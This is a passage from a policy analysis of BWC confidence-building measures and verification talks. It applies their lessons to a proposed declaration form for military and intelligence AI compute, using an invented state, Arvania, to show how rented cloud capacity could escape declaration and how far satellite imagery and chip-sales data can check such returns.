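On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and would pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. This was a notable change of tone from the country that had ended the protocol negotiations. But Trump did not explain what information the system would use, who would run it, or what would happen if it detected something suspicious.

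AI could plausibly help with several of the measures VEREX studied. It could translate returns, compare them with earlier years, and search scientific papers, contracts and satellite images for laboratories that a state had not declared. For instance, an AI system could have detected that the chambers at Edgewood appeared in a public report but not in the American returns.

An AI system would help much less with secret work that leaves no public record, and a list of equipment would not be enough for it to determine whether a laboratory's purpose was defensive. Governments would also have to agree on what data to give the system and how to check its conclusions. A state that distrusts an American intelligence assessment is unlikely to accept the same accusation from an American AI system. Somebody would still have to ask the accused state for an explanation, and perhaps visit the site, which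 would raise most of the questions that divided members in 2001.

The proposal has had little visible effect on the negotiations. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper was an Iranian one about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events. The draft of 1 October 2025, issued a week after Trump's speech, would have a future group consider scientific developments that could make new verification measures possible. This provision could cover AI but does not mention it.

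American negotiators have been cautious about verification. In February 2026 they proposed that future talks cover compliance only with Articles I and II, the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy them, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation, and others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as the ban on helping another state acquire biological weapons.

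In August the United States objected to a reference to "possible legally binding measures", while Russia said it could accept only a legally binding mechanism. When the chair asked whether the United States could agree to Russia's preferred wording, the American delegate replied, "we cannot do that", according to the United Nations transcript. Canada suggested keeping legally binding measures as one possibility, which was close to what members had accepted in 2022.

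Both positions could prevent progress. An AI system that relied on voluntary information would have the same gaps as the CBMs, since a state could withhold what it did not want analyzed. But if members rule out everything short of a binding treaty, they may lose practical steps, such as trial inspections, that could show whether one would work.

### What the draft would change

The draft would not make anyone responsible for checking a CBM return. Most of its provisions on the forms are about helping governments that struggle to complete them. The table compares current practice with the October 2025 version of the draft, parts of which delegates have since revised.

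| Subject | Present practice | Draft of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the forms | No fixed schedule | One review in every five-year cycle |
| Training | Mostly voluntary donations | Regular courses, paid for partly from members' regular contributions |
| Use of returns | Support unit publishes participation figures | Unit also compiles facts to show trends and needs |
| Foreign cooperation | No specific question | States report on assistance and cooperation programs where applicable |
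| Support unit staff | Four, one of them temporary | Seven permanent posts |

The line about foreign cooperation could matter more than it appears to. If the United States had been required to report its help for foreign laboratories, its returns might have mentioned the program in Ukraine, regardless of who controlled the buildings. But the wording is loose enough that a government could decide a military research contract was not "assistance". The line would also cover much less than Russia's proposed form on military biological work abroad.

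Delegates have changed some of these provisions. In February 2026 they agreed on the paragraph about the support unit's staff only by leaving the numbers blank. The October draft had also included a platform for states to share lessons from voluntary transparency activities, such as visits. By 17 August 2026, as France complained, the section contained no transparency measures except the CBMs and one disputed sentence encouraging states to consider others.

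That sentence had become part of a bargain. Russia wanted members to consider existing proposals for new forms, including its own, and opposed singling out voluntary measures that other states favored. France and Germany wanted to keep the reference to those measures. Delegates also argued over whether to "develop" new forms or only "consider developing" them. Australia, Japan and the United States preferred "consider developing" because it did not commit anyone to a result.

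Peru's delegation produced a compromise that balanced changes to the CBMs with voluntary measures. After Iran and the United States asked for more time, delegates accepted the compromise on the afternoon of 21 August, which completed provisional agreement on the CBM section.

Even if members adopt the report in December, the questions on Form A will stay the same for now. Under the text discussed on 17 August, members would prepare changes for the Eleventh Review Conference, which the chair expects in 2032. If that conference approved a new form and states used it from the next annual deadline, the first revised returns would arrive in April 2033, more than 40 years after members wrote the current biodefense questions.

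Verification would also take years. Delegates broadly agree that the 2027 review conference should create another working group on verification. Under the October draft, that group would study on-site and off-site measures, investigations, a possible new organization, and mandatory declarations "harmonized with existing and possible future CBMs". It too would report to the review conference after the 2027 one. The chair has asked members to find interim steps so that the new bodies can start work soon after 2027, but mandatory declarations would still need a further agreement.

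### Whether voluntary forms help or delay verification

The October draft gives some support to the view that voluntary forms prepare the way for mandatory declarations. Its plan to harmonize mandatory declarations with the CBMs assumes that negotiators would build on the existing questions, as the protocol's negotiators did in the 1990s. Officials who have compiled returns already know which ministries to ask and which laboratories are hard to classify. The draft also encourages states to test verification measures with industry and report what they learn, so negotiators would have practical results to work from.

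This preparation is useful but has not been enough. By 2001 members had 14 years of experience with the forms, a technical study and a detailed draft treaty, and they still failed to add checks. Governments had not agreed to accept the risks of inspection, and filling in more forms would not have changed that.

The rival claim is that voluntary forms reduce the pressure for verification by letting governments appear to act. The best evidence for this is that members adopted the confidence-building measures (CBMs) in 1986 as a compromise, after some had called for binding verification. An annual exchange gives diplomats something to improve at every conference, and rising participation can look like progress even if nobody learns more about secret programs. The present report seems to address this danger when it states that CBMs "can complement but should not substitute for verification".

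But the later history does not fit this claim very well. In 1991 members expanded the forms and launched VEREX at the same conference. They negotiated the protocol for six years while the forms were in use, and when the United States rejected it, Mahley did not argue that the CBMs made verification unnecessary. Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, after participation had been rising for several years. If the forms were relieving much of the pressure for verification, rising participation should have made its return less likely.

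The forms may still have delayed inspections, because nobody can know how hard members would have pushed for them in 1986 without the forms. The evidence suggests only that any such effect was small compared with that of governments' fears for their military and commercial secrets and their doubts about catching cheaters. If members abolished the CBMs, those objections would remain, and governments would lose the few facts that the forms provide.

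## What a declaration of national-security AI compute would contain

BWC members have had a form to fill in since 1987. No comparable form appears to exist for military AI, and no known agreement requires a government to tell others how many AI chips its armed forces or intelligence agencies own or rent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals on compute as conceptual or in early negotiation. We therefore have to start from those proposals and the biological form to work out what a declaration might contain.

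### What exists now

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company carries out the work. The Act's explanatory *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that an EU treaty article leaves national security to member states and that defense policy has a special character and is subject to international law.

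According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal debate site, national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. A system that police share with an intelligence agency, for example, could be hard to classify. Removing the exclusion would not by itself produce a count of military chips, because the Act regulates AI systems and models rather than hardware.

A US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 instructs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaces one the Biden administration issued in October 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

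International talks on military AI have so far mostly concerned how armed forces should use it. In February 2026, officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, to consider a non-binding declaration, which the United States and China declined to sign. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) lists principles that include human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command and training for personnel, but no exchange of information about chips. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, describes the two countries as increasingly detached from this dialogue, at least for now. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026.

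### What researchers would have states declare

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) presents the proceedings of a workshop on voluntary measures for AI, with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, universities and research groups. Most of the detailed proposals since then have come from researchers who want a binding agreement and see declarations as the first step toward inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on how owners use their chips.

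One of the most detailed registers is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. Each member would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and researchers give the capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents.) The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Members would submit it within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days, whereas BWC returns are due once a year.

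MIRI's draft covers every such cluster within a member's jurisdiction, including those at military sites. But the treaty's technical body could adjust its checks to the sensitivity of a site, for example by relying more on automated monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues write that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers. They also accept that having different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if members thought the rules were unfair.

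The register has no field for who uses the chips. It would list all of a cloud company's chips, but a reader could not tell which ones an intelligence agency had rented.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which organizations confidentially declare the large clusters they own and what they use large clusters for, whether as owners or as customers. Its examples are AI companies and cloud providers, but a defense ministry with thousands of chips would also qualify. Chips in many locations count as one cluster if a single entity controls them, which matters a great deal for cloud computing.

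Two proposals resemble the BWC forms more closely because they would start without inspections. Scher and colleagues describe a path to their treaty that begins with the United States and China making annual confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. Each disclosure would cover a system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centers. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centers are and give updates on their internal AI capabilities. A government could read either proposal as covering only civilian systems.

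Whether states count data centers or chips also matters for military sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers requiring states to declare every data center above about 5 megawatts (MW), and warns that this might include buildings that run a government's classified networks. More than 80 percent of data center power goes to work other than AI, so most of the declared buildings would have no AI chips. Counting chips avoids much of this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and suggests fitting verification devices to some government and military data centers, which could stay cut off from outside networks and release only short statements that they had complied. A BWC-style form needs neither these devices nor any other new technology.

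### From Form A to a compute form

The table adapts the main items in Form A to a declaration of compute. It is an invented example that no government has proposed.

| Form A | Illustrative compute form |
|---|---|
| Name and location of each facility | Name and location of each site |
| Laboratory floor area | Number and type of AI chips, capacity in H100-equivalents, and electrical power |
| Containment level | Size threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents |
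| Whether the defense ministry pays | Who owns the chips, who operates the site, and which military or intelligence body uses them |
| Share of spending that goes to contractors | Share of capacity leased from companies |
| General description of the work | General purpose, such as training models or running finished ones |
| Outdoor aerosol studies | Training runs above an agreed size |

A declaration would need to give a data center's power capacity, number of chips and computing capacity in H100-equivalents, although one measure of size is enough for a laboratory. The number of chips is misleading on its own because newer chips do more work. For example, a 100 MW site could run 100,000 H100s if each needed 1 kW, including cooling and other equipment. If the owner replaced them with chips that each did the work of 2.5 H100s and needed 2 kW, the number of chips would fall by half to 50,000,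 but computing capacity would grow by a quarter to 125,000 H100-equivalents.

Asking for all three figures also lets readers check them against one another. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, so a declaration of 10,000 H100s and 100 MW at one site would need an explanation. Figures that are consistent could still be false, as could the spending figures in Germany's return.

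The size threshold is harder to apply to compute, because a cluster's size indicates less about risk than a laboratory's containment level does. A state could train a model on a very large cluster and then run it on a small one, and Baker and colleagues note that the most advanced AI may not need large-scale use to be dangerous.

Researchers also disagree about where to set the threshold. MIRI's draft sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, while Baker and colleagues have thousands of chips in mind. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would regulate clusters above 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. One H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit format that MIRI uses, so those limits are roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The illustrative form uses 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, so that a defense ministry would not have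 to report every research server.

Any such threshold would quickly become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep covering models of the same ability, a threshold of 1,000 would have to fall to about 37 after three years and about four after five. A compute form would therefore need a quicker way to make changes than the BWC forms have, such as letting a technical body adjust the threshold.

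### A return from an invented state

In a hypothetical state called Arvania, the defense ministry owns a 100 MW data center that nobody else uses. The intelligence agency rents capacity under a classified contract from a commercial cloud company, which has ten data centers with 100,000 H100s in each. The agency uses 8,000 of the chips in each data center, or 80,000 in all. To keep the conversion between power and chips simple, every chip in Arvania is an H100 that needs 1 kilowatt.

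| Field | Military site | Classified cloud share |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One site | Ten commercial data centers |
| Owner | Defense ministry | Cloud company |
| User | Armed forces | Intelligence agency |
| Capacity used | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 80,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power for that capacity | 100 MW | 80 MW |
| Share of each building's capacity | 100% | 8% |
| General purpose | Training and running models | Running models |

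A complete return would therefore list 180,000 H100-equivalents and 180 MW, with 44 percent of the capacity leased. The rule for including a site determines whether Arvania has to declare all of this capacity.

### How the cloud share drops out

Suppose a compute form borrowed Form A's "substantial proportion" test and Arvania took "substantial" to mean a quarter of a site's capacity. Arvania would have to fill in a sheet for the military site but not for any of the ten cloud buildings, because the agency uses only 8 percent of each. A threshold of 10 percent would give the same result.

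| Rule for what Arvania declares | Declared | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where national-security bodies use at least 25% of capacity | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Sites where they use at least 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| All capacity they use, if the national total is at least 1,000 | 180,000 | 0 |

Under the first rule, Arvania could leave out almost half of its national-security compute and still follow the instructions. If the agency rented 2,500 of the 5,000 chips in a small company's building, Arvania would have to declare them because the agency's share there would be 50 percent, while the 80,000 chips in the large cloud would stay off the form. If the cloud company doubled in size, the agency could rent almost twice as many chips from it without the agency's share rising above 8 percent.

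An agency can avoid a fixed chip threshold for each site by spreading its work over more buildings, as the second row shows. The third rule prevents this by adding up everything that national-security bodies use before applying the threshold. It follows the same logic as Baker and colleagues' definition of a cluster. Once the total passes 1,000, the state declares all of it, including small amounts at individual sites.

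If the compute form kept Form A's question about spending on contractors, a return under the first rule would still show that Arvania paid a good deal to outside suppliers. But a reader could not work out the number of chips from that spending without knowing the price, and the contract might also cover software and storage. The national total should therefore appear in the program summary as well as on the site sheets.

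The proportion rule also depends on what counts as one site. Suppose the cloud company moved all the agency's work into a separate hall at one campus, with its own guards and no outside connection. If Arvania treated the hall as the site, the agency would use all of it and Arvania would have to submit a sheet. If it treated the whole campus as the site, the agency's share might again be too small to require one. Under the total rule, this choice would affect how Arvania described the location but not how much capacity it declared.

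Even the total rule needs a definition of "use". An agency that reserves 8,000 chips clearly uses them. It is less clear what to count if the agency sends questions to a commercial model that serves thousands of other customers on the same chips, or if it pays a company to train a model and receives the finished model. The form could cover dedicated chips and any training done under contract, and leave out ordinary purchases of AI services. That would keep the form manageable, but some military work would go undeclared.

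Rented capacity can change from hour to hour, so the form also has to specify a period. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours. Their treaty would ban training above that limit, which is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. At the same rate, 80,000 chips would need about three and a half hours. An agency that rented them only for that long would average about 32 H100-equivalents over the year, far below the threshold of 1,000. The form should therefore ask for the highest capacity used at any one time as well as the yearly average.

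Some rented chips may be in another country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the location of these data centers as an increasingly strategic choice. MIRI's register lists chips by jurisdiction, so the host country would report them and the foreign agency using them would not appear. A rule based on use would require the agency's own government to declare the chips, wherever they are. This would avoid a gap like the one in Form A for laboratories that one state pays for and another owns.

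### What a defense ministry would resist

Governments would probably object most to the field for purpose. Baker and colleagues consider information about how an organization uses compute far more sensitive than information about what it owns. Their declarations of use would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training code. A rival could exploit these directly, so Baker and colleagues would protect them with technology that reveals only the result of a check. The illustrative form does not ask for anything like that. But even a short entry such as "analysis of intercepted messages", next to a figure of 80,000 chips, would show other governments how much effort Arvania was putting into the work, so a ministry would probably write only "defense research".

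Arvania would also be reluctant to name the cloud company and its buildings. A foreign intelligence service would learn whose staff to recruit and whose network to attack. In a war, an enemy might treat a building that also serves banks and hospitals as a military target. The company would also have reason to object, because foreign customers might leave if they learned that it worked for an intelligence agency.

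Declaring chip types could be awkward for a state that depends on foreign suppliers, and more so for one that has evaded export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. A government that declared smuggled chips would admit buying them and help investigators find the seller. Serial numbers, which MIRI's register includes and the illustrative form does not, would make tracing easier still. MIRI also asks how the chips are connected. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one, so the answer would help show whether a site could train models or only run them.

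Arvania has less reason to keep the location of its military site secret. Koopmanschap and Barten consider data centers above about 10 MW mostly detectable by satellite unless the owner deliberately hides them, and Arvania's site is ten times that size. Baker and colleagues accept that an enemy could use declared locations to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty of 1991, under which the two countries exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because START I also provided for inspections. If nobody checked the declarations, Arvania would give away its own coordinates and might receive an incomplete list in return.

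A ministry might find the national total easiest to accept, particularly if it could report a range. But a range can hide what the total is meant to reveal. If the form used a band from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents, Arvania would tick the same box whether or not it counted the cloud share. Bands of 50,000 would separate the two answers, but they would also show rivals more precisely how fast the program was growing.

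## Whether the biological record carries over to compute

Arvania is invented, but almost forty years of BWC returns show how real governments have handled similar choices about what to declare. Researchers have turned to that experience before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) includes the BWC among its case studies for AI governance. A pessimist could argue from the biological record like this:

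1. When nobody checks declarations, many states file late, file partial returns or do not file.
2. States that do file leave out their most sensitive work.
3. A clean return from a cheater looks the same as one from an honest state.
4. National-security compute resembles biodefense in the respects that produced these results.

The pessimist concludes that other governments would learn little from unverified compute declarations. The comparison between biology and compute needs the most scrutiny in this argument, because a large data center is much easier to see than a laboratory.

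### Which states would have to file

About 60 percent of BWC members filed declarations in 2024. That figure is a poor forecast for compute declarations, because many of the states that didn't file are small and short of staff, and few of them are likely to own or rent much military compute.

Suppose 190 states join a compute exchange and five of them hold nearly all the national-security AI chips. If all but those five file returns, the participation rate is 97 percent, but the returns cover almost none of the chips. A better measure would be the share of the world's national-security compute that appears in returns. Nobody knows the total, but even a rough estimate would direct attention to the states that hold the most.

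On that measure the BWC record looks more encouraging, since the five permanent members of the Security Council submitted 97 percent of their possible returns from 1987 to 2021. But they were filing under a treaty that bans biological weapons, so a large military power that stopped would have invited suspicion. No treaty bans military compute, so a state could decline to declare it without seeming to hide a violation. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign the declaration of principles on military AI in A Coruña, even though it did not require them to report any figures. If either country refused to file, the other would have little reason to continue.

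The low overall filing rate is therefore a weak objection to compute declarations. Refusal by two or three governments would be a much stronger objection, and the BWC record is little help in predicting whether they would refuse.

### Whether secrecy would have the same effect

The secrecy rules and poor communication between agencies that can keep projects out of BWC returns would also affect declarations of compute. Arvania's intelligence agency would have to volunteer that it rents 80,000 chips, and the official compiling the return might not know to ask.

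A chip count reveals less than a description of an experiment. A state that declares 100,000 chips shows how much it is spending on AI, but not what its models can do. A ministry could give the total and withhold the purpose, so it has less reason to omit the whole entry to protect secrets.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to keep secret. Unlike the Pentagon's small germ factory in Nevada, a 100 MW data center needs a substation, rows of cooling equipment and a large construction crew.

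These differences suggest that states would tend to omit compute that others cannot detect. Experts told Shearer and colleagues that BWC members were unlikely to report anything that others could not already find out. If defense ministries behaved the same way, they would declare the big dedicated sites that satellites can photograph and leave out the capacity they rent. Their declarations would be accurate wherever readers could check them, which might lead readers to trust the rest too much.

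### Counting chips instead of judging purpose

A laboratory's compliance with the BWC depends on the purpose of its work, but a rule about compute could set a numerical limit. If states agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size, or run an unmonitored cluster above a certain capacity, inspectors would have to find and count the chips, or measure the computation they had done, but would not need to guess at anyone's intentions.

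That advantage exists only if there is a limit. Exchanging declarations does not in itself set one, so a country could declare a very large number of chips without breaking any rule. Other governments would then wonder what the chips were for, much as they do with biodefense laboratories.

Defining national-security compute also raises the question of purpose again, because someone has to decide which organizations count as military or intelligence bodies. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*, which relays a CNBC investigation, reports that scientists at the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang trained a model to identify aircraft, warships and military installations in satellite images. The company openly described the defense uses of its technology, but because it is a commercial operator, China could say that the company's chips don't belong on any military declaration form.

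Chang Guang's scientists used only 16 Nvidia A800 chips, an older type. That is below the 1,000 H100-equivalents in the illustrative form and even the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. The United States sanctioned the company in May 2026, accusing it of supplying images that enabled Iranian strikes on American forces. China denies that its commercial satellites were involved, and Business Today reports that it is unclear whether the model processed those images. Even if the charge is false, the training run shows that a military can benefit from AI trained on too few chips for any practical count to include.

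Counting therefore works best for concerns about scale, such as who could train the most capable models or run very large numbers of them. It does not solve the definitional problem. MIRI's register avoids that problem by covering every large cluster, civilian or military, which would make omissions harder to excuse but would also require declarations from a whole industry.

### What outsiders can find

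*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about hardware. A government reading unchecked declarations could use only the first group. That group includes satellite images, and the evidence on how much they reveal has improved considerably since late 2025.

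Much of this evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that finds data centers through news, company statements, permits and satellite images, and estimates their size. In November 2025 it covered 13 of the largest sites in the United States. Its *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 it covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its *Methodology* puts that share at 46 percent for 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

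Koopmanschap and Barten calculated a much lower figure in July 2026, with Epoch's identified sites holding 15 percent of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Part of the gap may come from sites that Epoch added later, and part from counting chips instead of computing capacity. Either way, a small group working mostly from public sources has located a large share of the world's AI compute, though another large share remains unlocated.

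Epoch AI's size estimates are accurate enough to expose a large misstatement. It counts a site's cooling units, measures their fans and calculates how much heat they can remove, which indicates how much power the chips use. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Arvania truthfully declared a 100 MW site, an outside estimate would usually be between 71 and 140 MW. A declaration that omitted the site would look false at once, but one that understated its power by a fifth might go unnoticed.

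Converting power into computing capacity adds another source of error, because chips differ in efficiency. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for two American sites and its figures from *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger* for the two Chinese sites.

| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
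| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

At these rates, 100 MW could power about 48,000 to 124,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the compute, an outsider therefore needs to know the type of chip as well as the power, and the chip type can't be seen from a building's roof. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips were difficult to determine from satellite images.

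Satellite images are better for checking claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August, though the developer may have meant something different by its announcement.

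xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis. Aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, and xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Residents could call 35 turbines excessive because the permits gave them a figure to compare with the photographs, and a declaration could serve the same purpose.

Outsiders can also follow sites in China, where they have fewer public documents. Epoch AI concluded that one building at Huawei's Horinger site was in operation, partly because an August 2026 image showed colored blurs on some of the cooling fans. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia that was still under construction. That information came from people familiar with the matter, so outsiders did not have to rely on satellite images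 alone.

However, these are all commercial sites, and their owners had advertised some of them. An army would not issue a press release or apply for a permit that would appear in a searchable public database. Epoch's methods might work as well on a military site once someone knew where to look, but nobody has published a test of how many military sites those methods would find.

### Small sites and rented capacity

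Detection gets much harder as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10 MW site usually needs cooling installations that look unusual on a building of its size, while the equipment at a 1 MW site resembles that of a hospital or hotel. They also think a determined state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding the larger one would be difficult.

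More efficient chips will weaken detection further. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site with 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years without using more electricity.

Chip sales records offer a separate check. Scher and colleagues think they would give some assurance against secret state projects, because even a classified program has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. They suggest inspectors could examine a sample of the records instead of all of them. The public evidence is less precise. Exact sales figures are often undisclosed, so researchers work from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

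Even so, researchers had traced 15.7 million (78 percent) of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count to the companies that owned them. They think about a million would likely remain unaccounted for after a fuller search. That is ten times the number at Arvania's military site, so sales data could not rule out a large undeclared cluster.

Tracing rented chips to their owner does not show who uses them. All 80,000 chips that Arvania's intelligence agency leases would count as traced, because they belong to a well-known cloud company and sit in buildings that anyone can photograph. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a data center or what portion they use, even when its analysis of the building is otherwise complete. It lists the chips at the Ulanqab site as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that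 the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless sellers and cloud companies check their customers.

Biology has no close equivalent to this problem. A state may hide biodefense work inside a civilian laboratory, but someone still has to handle the organisms there. An intelligence agency can use a commercial data center without sending anyone to the site.

### What a clean compute return would prove

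The formula for unchecked returns helps show how much this matters. Here q is the probability that a state has left a certain kind of compute out of its return. The chance of exposure, d, is the probability that outsiders find the building multiplied by the probability that they then connect it to the military or an intelligence agency. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

| | Dedicated military site | Share of a commercial cloud |
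|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the building | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of identifying the user, once found | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Chance of exposure, d | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| If q was 0.2, it falls to | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| If q was 0.6, it falls to | 0.13 | 0.58 |

If nobody has found an undeclared military site, a reader can be fairly confident that the state has no large one. But the reader learns almost nothing about rented capacity, even though the buildings that house it are equally easy to find. As in the biological case, the search, rather than the declaration, reduces uncertainty.

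The 0.90 also depends on the site being well above 10 MW. The chance of finding a dedicated cluster of 1,000 chips might be closer to that of finding a small laboratory, and the biological comparison would then hold quite well.

Pessimism about declarations is therefore wrong for large dedicated sites, where outside detection makes a false declaration risky, as it did not for Project Coast or most of Biopreparat. For small sites and cloud contracts, the biological record may even give too hopeful a picture, because the Soviet program employed thousands of specialists who could defect, while only a few people might know about a contract for computing time.

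### The case for a voluntary start

People who favor unchecked declarations as a first step can accept all of this and still argue that any later system of checks will need a list to start from. Their argument does not depend on returns catching cheaters. In Koopmanschap and Barten's framework, states bring most existing capacity under control by declaring it when they join an agreement, and inspectors then search for whatever remains hidden.

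Delay makes the search for hidden chips harder. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to search among chips sold before tracking began, but that stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Even a rough early declaration would give investigators a dated statement to compare with any sales records they later obtained.

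Outside analysts could also use public returns. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes how a specialist in nuclear arsenals combines budget documents, treaty disclosures, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. When a site is declared, such a researcher knows where to look and has a claim to test.

Having to report its total every year would also help a government keep track of its own compute. Its defense ministry would need a contact point and a way of counting chips across its agencies, and might discover contracts that nobody had added up. The declarations would also be easier to review than BWC returns because there would be fewer important filers. BWC members struggle to read more than a hundred returns in six languages, but two governments exchanging a few pages each could study every line.

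The BWC record supports the claims about habits and self-knowledge. It gives less support to the hope that declarations lead to verification, since BWC members had 14 years of practice with the forms when the verification protocol failed. Starting with voluntary declarations does little to persuade governments to accept verification, though it makes verification easier to build if they want it.

### False reassurance and the target list

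Opponents worry that officials will read too much into a declaration. A minister who reads that Arvania has 100,000 chips, and whose own analysts confirm the site from satellite images, may take that figure as the national total and plan accordingly, when the true total is 180,000. Without the declaration, the minister would have known that the figure was only a minimum.

Declarations could also help an enemy. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority, because data center interruptions could endanger vital national functions. Recent fighting has made the danger more concrete. FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* reports that MizarVision posted satellite images of American forces around the start of the war with Iran in February 2026, and that Iran later attacked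 several of the facilities and assets shown. The report does not establish that Iran relied on the images.

That example also supports declaring sites, because MizarVision found the bases without a declaration. An enemy that can buy satellite images already has the coordinates of any 100 MW data center it cares about, so declaring a large, dedicated site adds little to that danger.

Naming the cloud data centers that an intelligence agency uses would show an enemy which of a company's buildings do military work, something satellites cannot reveal. The entry that would tell other governments the most is therefore also the one that a state has the best reason to withhold, and no choice of wording removes that conflict. A state could reduce it by reporting how much cloud capacity its agencies use without saying where. Other governments would then know roughly how large the rented share was,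 but they would have to take the number on trust.

### What the BWC record suggests changing

A compute exchange should let states say openly that they are withholding something, so that readers do not have to interpret an empty page, as they do with BWC returns. If the compute form had a line for classified capacity, Arvania could enter 80,000 H100-equivalents there and leave out the company, the buildings and the purpose. A state could still lie on that line, but an honest one would no longer have to choose between exposing a secret and filing a misleading total, and officials could not later claim that the form had no place for the information.

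The total has to include shared facilities, whatever share of each building the government uses. A "substantial proportion" test like Form A's could leave out rented cloud capacity, as in the Arvania example, and that capacity is most of what outsiders cannot see.

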